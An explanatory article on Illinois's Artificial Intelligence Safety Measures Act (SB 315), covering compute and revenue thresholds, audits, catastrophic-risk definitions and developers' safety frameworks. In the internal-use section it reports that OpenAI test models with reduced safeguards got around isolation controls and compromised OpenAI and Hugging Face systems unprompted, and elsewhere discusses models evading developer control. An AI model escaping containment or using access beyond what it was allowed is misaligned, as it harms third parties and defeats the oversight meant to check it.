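# The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)

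## What the Illinois law requires and the terms it uses

On July 6, 2026, in Chicago, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the Act), which regulates the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It began as Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), sponsored by Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, and is now Public Act 104-0538. Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind, after California and New York. Its novelty is a yearly audit: the largest developers will have to hire an independent outsider to check whether they have met the Act's main requirements. Lawyers at Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the two earlier laws, and another law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), finds no analog to it in either. (Latham & Watkins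 date the signing to July 7, but the ceremony took place on the 6th.)

According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Pritzker told the audience that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen said the Act aims to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Most of the Act concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. It has no rules on privacy, discrimination or jobs.

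The drafters took much of the text from two earlier state laws, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. The first is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. In Brookings' view, much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claim to follow. The second is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and the state amended in March 2026.

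### The technical terms

A *foundation model* is an AI system that a developer trains once, at great expense, and people can then use for many different purposes. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples, but a spam filter is not, because it does only one job. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce. The Illinois General Assembly defined the term similarly. The model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

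Training produces a very long list of numbers, the *model weights*. The Act defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, explains that weights scale the signals passing between a network's artificial neurons, step by step, until the network produces an output. Weights matter to lawmakers mainly because people can copy them. A thief who gets the file has the model, without having paid to train it and without any of the developer's monitoring. The Act therefore addresses the security of weights that a developer has not released. Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have deliberately published their models' weights, and such models are called "open-weight".

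*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications of two numbers, used to produce a model's weights. The Act applies to foundation models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and calls these *frontier models*. (The state's web version of the statute omits the superscript and reads "1026".) A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need about three years to perform that many. The Act counts total operations, including any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. This total is easily confused with speed, partly because the abbreviation FLOPs is used for both; CSIS spells it out as operations per second.

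Lawmakers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for how capable the model is and how much harm it could do. Bommasani and colleagues explain that compute has the practical advantage of being measurable early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, because it has to budget for it, while test results require a model to test and the number of people affected is known only once the model is in use. A developer that learns it is covered only after release can hardly go back and apply precautions meant for development. Compute measurements are also fairly well standardised, unlike benchmark scores.

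President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the figure of 10^26, and according to CSIS it has remained the reference point for most state bills since. One weakness is that outsiders cannot easily verify how much compute a company used unless they can monitor its machines. A more serious one is that compute is only loosely related to danger. When Newsom vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill in 2024, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, or more so. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using training compute as the only criterion. Illinois also considers the developer's revenue, but only to determine how much a frontier developer has to do, so this does not extend the law to smaller models. Most of the duties fall on a *large frontier developer*, which is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding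 year, counting its affiliates.

The term *system card* (or model card) comes from industry practice. It refers to the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. Leading companies published system cards before any state required them, and the cards can run to hundreds of pages. The Act lets a developer include the required disclosures for a new model in its system card, so a company with a thorough card may have little new to write.

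### The duties

The Act imposes seven main duties, some on every frontier developer and some only on the large ones.

| Duty | Who owes it | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Write, publish and follow protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and review them every year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones owe more | Publish basic facts about each new or substantially modified model by the time of its release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
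| Internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months |
| Compliance audit | Large frontier developers | Hire an independent third party each year to check compliance, and publish its report with redactions |
| Incident reports | All frontier developers | Report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
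| Employee protections | All frontier developers; large ones owe more | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report dangers or violations; large developers also run an anonymous internal channel |
| Registration | Large frontier developers | File a disclosure statement with the state, renew it every year and pay a share of the cost of running the law |

The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers may not misstate how far they follow their own frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

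A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year must still report incidents, refrain from retaliating against its safety staff and publish a short description of each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It does not need a safety framework, so it may have none for an auditor to review.

The Act's registration, incident reporting and employee protection provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives both dates correctly, but Dougherty mistakenly applies the 2028 date to the whole law.

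### The two state offices

The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) administers the Act, mostly by receiving information. It must set up a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and a confidential channel for the internal-use summaries. It also collects registrations, publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and divides the cost of administering the Act among them. From January 1, 2029, it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the Act that it recommends.

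IEMA-OHS has the power to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on audits. A developer that declares it will follow a designated federal rule then counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it follows that rule. This power could matter a good deal if the federal government acts. The legislature gave the agency no express role in deciding what a good safety framework contains. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that IEMA-OHS could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, a sign that the Act leaves much open.

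The Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, enforces the Act. Incident reports and redacted audit reports go to both the Attorney General's office and IEMA-OHS. Covered employees, the staff whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a danger or a violation through the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. Only the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for the Act's main civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million for any later violation. IEMA-OHS can also fine a company, after a hearing, for failing to register or for filing false information, so Latham & Watkins' description of enforcement as exclusive to the Attorney General is right only for the main penalties. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

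### Evaluation, audit and licence

News reports and legal commentary have described the audit in ways that imply a much stronger law. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) said the largest companies must "prove their systems are safe before those systems reach the public". The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* referred to "independent inspections of AI systems", and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) described third-party audits of AI models. CSIS, in an otherwise careful comparison, counts the audit as a mandatory third-party model evaluation. These accounts conflate testing a model, auditing a company and licensing a product.

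To *evaluate* a model is to test what it can do. An evaluator might give it virology problems that would stump most biologists, or a computer network to break into, and record how far it gets. Developers do much of this testing themselves before release, sometimes with outside help. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before public release, according to CSIS. The Illinois law does not require outside testing. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though the text seems to allow it to report that they were not involved at all.

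To *audit* a company under the Act is to check whether it has substantially complied with Section 10, which contains the framework and disclosure duties. The auditor reads the company's documents, including passages redacted from the public versions, examines its internal controls and reports the result. One of the developer's duties is to comply with its own framework, so many of the requirements come from a document the company wrote itself. If the framework promises a certain test before every release, the auditor can find out whether the company ran it, which is a separate question from whether the test was any good. Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, conceded to Dougherty that a company might do everything its framework lists, have the auditor confirm it, and still have a model that is "a risky thing to have out in the world".

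That makes the audit modest, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights put it, but still useful. Bommasani and colleagues argue that published information often does not provide accountability until someone independent can verify it. Without an auditor, the state and the public would mostly have to take the company's word that it had followed its framework, apart from what an employee chose to report.

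*Licensing* a product means forbidding its sale until a public authority approves it, as the United States does with new drugs. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful AI models in 2023. In the spring of 2026, the White House studied a process under which developers could release only models that had been proved safe, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme of early government access. The Illinois Act does not require a license. Developers decide for themselves when a model is ready, and they can publish the transparency report on the day of release, so the state may first learn of a model when the public does. The audit is annual, regardless of what the company has released.

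The registration rule in Section 18 is the closest thing in the Act to a licence. Once the Act is in force, a large frontier developer must have an up-to-date disclosure statement on file with IEMA-OHS and have paid its fee before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model in Illinois. The statement must give the company's names, addresses and principal owners, and three people the state can contact. IEMA-OHS may ask for more information, but the Act gives it no power to reject a filing because it thinks a model is dangerous.

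## Which models and companies are covered

A company's duties under the Act depend on two thresholds. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and if its group also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it is a large frontier developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls these thresholds "materially identical" to California's and New York's, so a company that already has to comply in those states will almost certainly have to comply in Illinois if it does business there.

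### Counting the operations

The usual way to estimate a language model's training compute is to multiply 6 by the number of parameters (the weights) and by the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is used because, for each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some parameters are active for any one token, and the formula counts only those. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, uses the formula this way and cautions that the result is an estimate rather than a measurement.

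For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The model is then a frontier model, because the Act's definition includes compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

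A company's method of counting could decide a case this close. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up three parts of reinforcement learning: generating the practice answers, running them through a reference model, and updating the weights. These take roughly 2, 2 and 6 operations per parameter per token, so the 5 × 10^25 operations in the example cover about 10 trillion tokens of practice answers. A developer that counted only the updates would get 3 × 10^25 for this stage and a total of 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The Act refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include all three parts.

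The Act is less clear about trial runs that come before the final one. They probably do not count, because the Act mentions only "the original training run" and later modifications. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated that research and experiments, not final training runs, used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The Act also does not address the computing that another model uses to write training data.

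A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so it needs to determine whether the Act applies before the model is finished.

### Revenue and the two tiers

The revenue test counts the gross revenue of the developer and all its affiliates, wherever it comes from. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Google DeepMind's revenue is therefore counted together with all of Alphabet's, including advertising revenue. Alibaba has a minority stake in Moonshot AI, the Chinese startup that makes the Kimi models, but Alibaba's revenue would count only if that stake amounted to control, which the Act does not define.

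Transparency reports, incident reporting, employee protections and the ban on misleading statements apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The safety framework, internal-use summaries, audit and registration requirements apply only to large frontier developers. A company that newly qualifies as large has at least 90 days before its audit duty begins. The main civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under the Act.

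### Deployment, persons and territory

A developer *deploys* a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given mainly for research, development or evaluation, so a developer can send an unreleased model to outside testers without first publishing a transparency report. A release to selected outsiders, like Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, would count as deployment if the recipients got the model mainly to use it rather than test it. A company that keeps its model in-house does not deploy it but is still a frontier developer, because that status depends on training.

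Only a *person* can be a frontier developer, and the Act's list of persons includes individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". A government that trained its own model would therefore have no duties under the Act, but a private contractor that trained one for it would. It is less clear whether the Act covers state-owned companies. One such company, Saudi Aramco, has trained a model that Epoch AI estimates used 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the Act's threshold.

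The registration duty applies to a large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State". The company does not need an office in Illinois. Offering a chatbot to people in Chicago probably counts as deploying the model partly in Illinois, and running the model in an Illinois data centre counts as operating it there. Latham & Watkins treat the "in this State" wording as a limit on the whole law, but it appears only in the registration section. The framework, audit and incident duties have no geographic wording. Illinois courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to, so those duties presumably also require some connection with Illinois. The missing wording matters most for a company that trains a model elsewhere and uses it only internally.

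The penalty for failing to register applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model". The Act never defines this term, which looks like a drafting slip. It most likely means a frontier model of a large frontier developer, since only large frontier developers have to register.

### Startups and open models

Jeremy Kudon runs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies that opposed the bill. He argued that the bill's definitions would cover companies the legislature did not have in mind. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) quotes him as saying that smaller companies that adapt open models "typically fall into that definition", and that $500 million in revenue is "actually not that much money" as the industry grows. In The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry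 concern*, he worried about companies that adjust an open model for lawyers or doctors.

Suppose a startup downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and uses another 10^22 to adapt it for legal work. The adapted model appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. It is less clear whether the startup is a frontier *developer*, which the Act defines as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. If that phrase refers only to the startup's own computing, the startup is far below the threshold. If it refers to all the computing that went into the model, the startup qualifies and Kudon is right.

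The first reading seems better. Under the second, the phrase would add nothing to the words "frontier model", and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. But Kudon has some support in the text, because the compute count includes changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", and the Act does not specify whose model that must be. California's SB 53 is clearer, because it refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use.

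Even if Kudon is right about the definition, the consequences for a small company would be modest. In committee he mainly complained about the cost of audits for startups with few or no lawyers, but a startup with less than $500 million in revenue would have only the lower tier's lighter duties, which do not include an audit.

The popular open models also tend to be well below the threshold. Cursor, a startup that makes AI coding tools, used a Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune (2026). The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. A startup could adapt that model many times without making a frontier model.

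Kudon has a better case on revenue, because the $500 million figure is not adjusted for inflation or industry growth. But the Act covers a company only if it also trains a model above the compute threshold. According to CSIS, California's vetoed 2024 bill and an early version of New York's RAISE Act paired a threshold of 10^26 operations with at least $100 million in computing costs, which gives some idea of how much training at that scale costs.

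The revenue test may exempt too many companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai had $106 million in revenue last year, while its market value at times passed $127 billion. A company like that could pay for a frontier model with investors' money and still be exempt from Illinois's safety framework, audit and registration requirements.

### Who is over both lines in late 2026

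No public list of frontier models is complete. CSIS reports that as of May 2026, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80. It counts all models built on one large training run as one, whereas Illinois requires a new transparency report for each substantially modified version a developer deploys.

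Many developers do not publish enough detail for others to calculate training compute. Epoch AI has sometimes estimated it from benchmark scores instead. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list from about mid-2025 put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, though CSIS counts the model as above it. An error of average size would account for the difference. Epoch AI does not use the method for "reasoning" models, which do extra computing before they answer.

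Spending is better evidence about the current leaders. Epoch AI identifies five labs at the frontier of computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is about a hundred times the $100 million that lawmakers once associated with a model at the 10^26 threshold. Much of this money goes to serving customers, but all five labs have probably passed 10^26.

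The companies' own behaviour also suggests that they are covered. Anthropic calls itself a frontier developer when it explains how it complies with SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

In the table below, the compute estimates are Epoch AI's, most of them from mid-2025.

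| Developer | Evidence on compute | Group revenue above $500 million | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26, Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 near or above the line; far larger budget since | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Yes | Large frontier developer |
| Google DeepMind | No precise estimate for recent models; among the five biggest users of compute | Yes, through Alphabet | Very likely a large frontier developer |
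| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 while still in training; among the five biggest users | Yes | Very likely a large frontier developer |
| Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA | No known model above the line | Yes | Possible |
| ByteDance, Huawei | Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25, Pangu Ultra at 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Not on known figures |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus at 3.6 × 10^25 | No, on last year's figure | Not on known figures |

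METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. Publishing a policy shows that these three take frontier AI seriously, but they may not have trained a model large enough to fall under the Act.

Chinese developers have had less computing power. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on efficiency. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the company's largest model, which has 104 billion active parameters. By the usual formula, the model would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. Alibaba's Qwen3 reportedly used 36 trillion. With that many tokens, Kimi K3 would reach about 2.2 × 10^25, and reinforcement learning would have to add more than three times that amount to bring the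 total to 10^26.

Revenue is less of an obstacle for Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, which is still billions of dollars, and the large Chinese technology groups can also count revenue from their other businesses. If one of those groups trains a big enough model and offers it in Illinois, it will be a large frontier developer, though the state might struggle to collect a penalty from it.

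### Compute as a guide to capability

Large differences in training compute are still a good guide to differences in what models can do, which is why Epoch AI could roughly infer one from the other. The link is much weaker near the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that other labs had found better training methods.

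Better training methods also let developers build more capable models while staying under the compute threshold. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an analysis on a technology blog, Moonshot got roughly 2.5 times as much out of its training compute with Kimi K3 as with Kimi K2. At that rate, 4 × 10^25 operations would achieve what previously took 10^26. Within hours of its launch in July 2026, Kimi K3 beat every closed model on a blind test of web coding.

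A comparison of hacking ability is more worrying, since cyberattacks are one of the dangers the Act addresses. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the closed models. Z.ai is probably outside the Act's upper tier, and perhaps outside the Act altogether.

The threshold will also cover more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and in 2025 it projected that more than 200 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2030. A higher threshold would exclude the ordinary models but still wouldn't cover small, dangerous ones.

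*California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models that are behind the frontier or made by smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's compute threshold. Illinois's IEMA-OHS has no such power and can only recommend that the legislature change the law.

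## Catastrophic risk and the published safety framework

A large frontier developer's safety framework must address *catastrophic risk*, as must its summaries to the state and much of its transparency report. The Act therefore mostly doesn't cover harms outside its definition of that term, however serious. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine call the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

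### The definition

A catastrophic risk, under the Act, is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster to which a frontier model materially contributes through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A property threshold of $1 million is incorrect; that amount is the maximum civil penalty for a first violation.

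The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
3. evades the control of its developer or its user.

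The single-incident condition excludes harm that builds up gradually. A model that helped ten thousand scammers steal $200,000 each would contribute to $2 billion in losses, but probably not in one incident.

The human oversight condition narrows the second item considerably. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious code but directs each step of the attack, even a billion-dollar loss might not count, because humans were supervising. A court might doubt, though, that a criminal's supervision is the "meaningful" kind the legislature intended. If the gang gave one instruction and the model planned and ran the attack alone, the loss would count. The weapons item has no such condition, so it can apply even when a person is in charge throughout.

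The Act excludes some harms even if they are large enough to count as catastrophic. One exclusion covers information that the public could already get, in much the same form, without using a foundation model. A developer can therefore defend a dangerous answer by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers scattered public facts and helps the user correct mistakes along the way. It probably does not cover this kind of help, because no library offers it, even if each fact may be in one.

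The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A separate provision excludes loss of equity value from property damage. Because the Act counts intangible property, a fall in a company's share price could otherwise exceed the $1 billion threshold. With the exclusion, an attack that caused $200 million in repair costs and a $5 billion loss in market value would be well below it.

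The Act does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk is "material". In practice, the developer makes that judgment first.

### The ten subjects

From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects.

Half of the framework's required disclosures concern finding and reducing risk. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations, such as filters or restricted access, after assessing a model against those thresholds. It must describe how it reviews the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess the risks and mitigations, and how it manages catastrophic risk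 from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The developer must explain how it protects unreleased model weights from tampering or theft by its own staff or outsiders, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

The remaining three cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, when it revisits and updates the framework, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry it out. The part on updates must include how the developer decides when it has changed a model enough to require a new transparency report.

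### What the Act leaves to the developer

The Act requires developers to set thresholds but does not specify what they should be. One company could decide that a model is dangerous once it can help a science graduate make a known pathogen, while another could wait until a model can help experts design a new one, and either would address the Act's requirement for thresholds. The Act also does not set a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back. A developer must describe how it reviews risk before a release, but it can find the risk high and release the model anyway, unless its own framework rules that out.

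The framework has legal force because the act requires a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. A company that breaks a promise in its framework breaks the law and could face a fine. But the company did not have to make the promise, so its lawyers have a reason to write "where appropriate" instead of "always". Such phrases are common in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For example, OpenAI estimates risks using its tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and draws on outside experts "as available and appropriate". There may be good reasons for this flexibility, but an auditor will find it hard to show that a company broke a promise worded that way.

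Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and describes its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI similarly has a Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation for its approach, including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". The companies evidently expect regulators to hold them to the documents written to meet legal requirements. The Attorney General might disagree, because the Act defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, and the voluntary policies seem to fit that description too.

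### Yearly reviews and the 30-day rule

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end with no changes. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The company does not need permission to change its framework, and it could apparently relax a requirement, release a model and publish its reasons three weeks later. The Act does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. It also does not make clear whether, during those weeks, the company has to follow the old version still on its website or the new one.

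Even so, the rule would make it harder to drop a promise quietly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned an early commitment about ASL-4, a planned tier of stricter safeguards. Anthropic's version history page did not highlight the change, though a linked marked-up PDF did discuss it. A company that made a material change like that to the framework the Illinois Act requires would have to publish its reasons conspicuously.

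### OpenAI's framework compared with the list

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* before Illinois passed its law, but much of the Illinois text is modeled on SB 53, so the framework is a fair guide to what the law requires on the ten subjects. The table's entries on the yearly review and the assignment of legal responsibility come from Blockport's short summary, *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

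| Subject | What OpenAI has published | Does it meet the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Draws on ISO 42001, the US government's NIST risk framework and METR's work on scaling policies | Yes, briefly |
| Capability thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Yes for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons; in part for the rest |
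| Mitigations | No deployment while the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels" | Yes, in general terms |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | A written justification, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group | Yes for deployment; in part for internal use |
| Third parties | Consultations with experts and some outside evaluations | Yes |
| Updates | A formal review at least every 12 months, and updates when capabilities change materially | Yes, on reviews and updates |
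| Security of weights | Encryption, monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logs | Yes |
| Incidents | A response plan that runs from detection to outside reporting | Yes |
| Internal governance | The advisory group, and a named company responsible for each legal regime | Yes |
| Risk from internal use | Covers internal models "in some cases" | In part |

OpenAI covers all ten, which partly reflects how little the Act demands. The tiers are the most concrete part. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without a human. Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps it from rising as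 chatbots improve.

OpenAI's tiers are weaker elsewhere. OpenAI has no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons and argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Its section on mitigations does not match safeguards to specific tiers, so a reader can't tell exactly what OpenAI would do if a model reached a more dangerous tier.

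The main gap is internal use, where OpenAI applies the framework to some models but only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Act gives that as one example of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company scientist who used an unreleased, unfiltered model to design a pathogen would also create such a risk, even if the model did not circumvent oversight.

Internal models can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

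### Safety cases

OpenAI has since described practices that go further than this document. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: sandboxes to contain a model during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use it, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, and it has introduced safety cases.

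OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk", of the kind other safety-critical industries use. A safety framework describes what a company will do with any model it builds, while a safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. Critics can challenge the argument's evidence or reasoning. For example, a framework might require only that a company test whether a model can escape from a sandbox. A safety case would also have to explain why passing that test is good evidence that the model will not escape in real use.

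OpenAI thinks it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate.

The Illinois Act does not require safety cases, but if OpenAI put them in its legal framework, it would have to produce them, and the auditor could check that it had. The same is true of the outside assessors that OpenAI began bringing in that November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. As long as such an arrangement is outside the framework, the company can end it without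 breaking its own rules.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Much depends on how a company words its thresholds. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets for AI that automates AI research. The company considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

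The acceleration test has two main conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect and double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress.

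Doubling here means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3 times as much compute and 3 times better algorithms, for a ninefold gain. To double that pace, the company would have to see about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year, rather than an 18-fold one.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two documents that Anthropic produced a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, the company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The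 words "or expect" made the second conclusion possible, since Anthropic could have waited if the wording had been "observe" alone.

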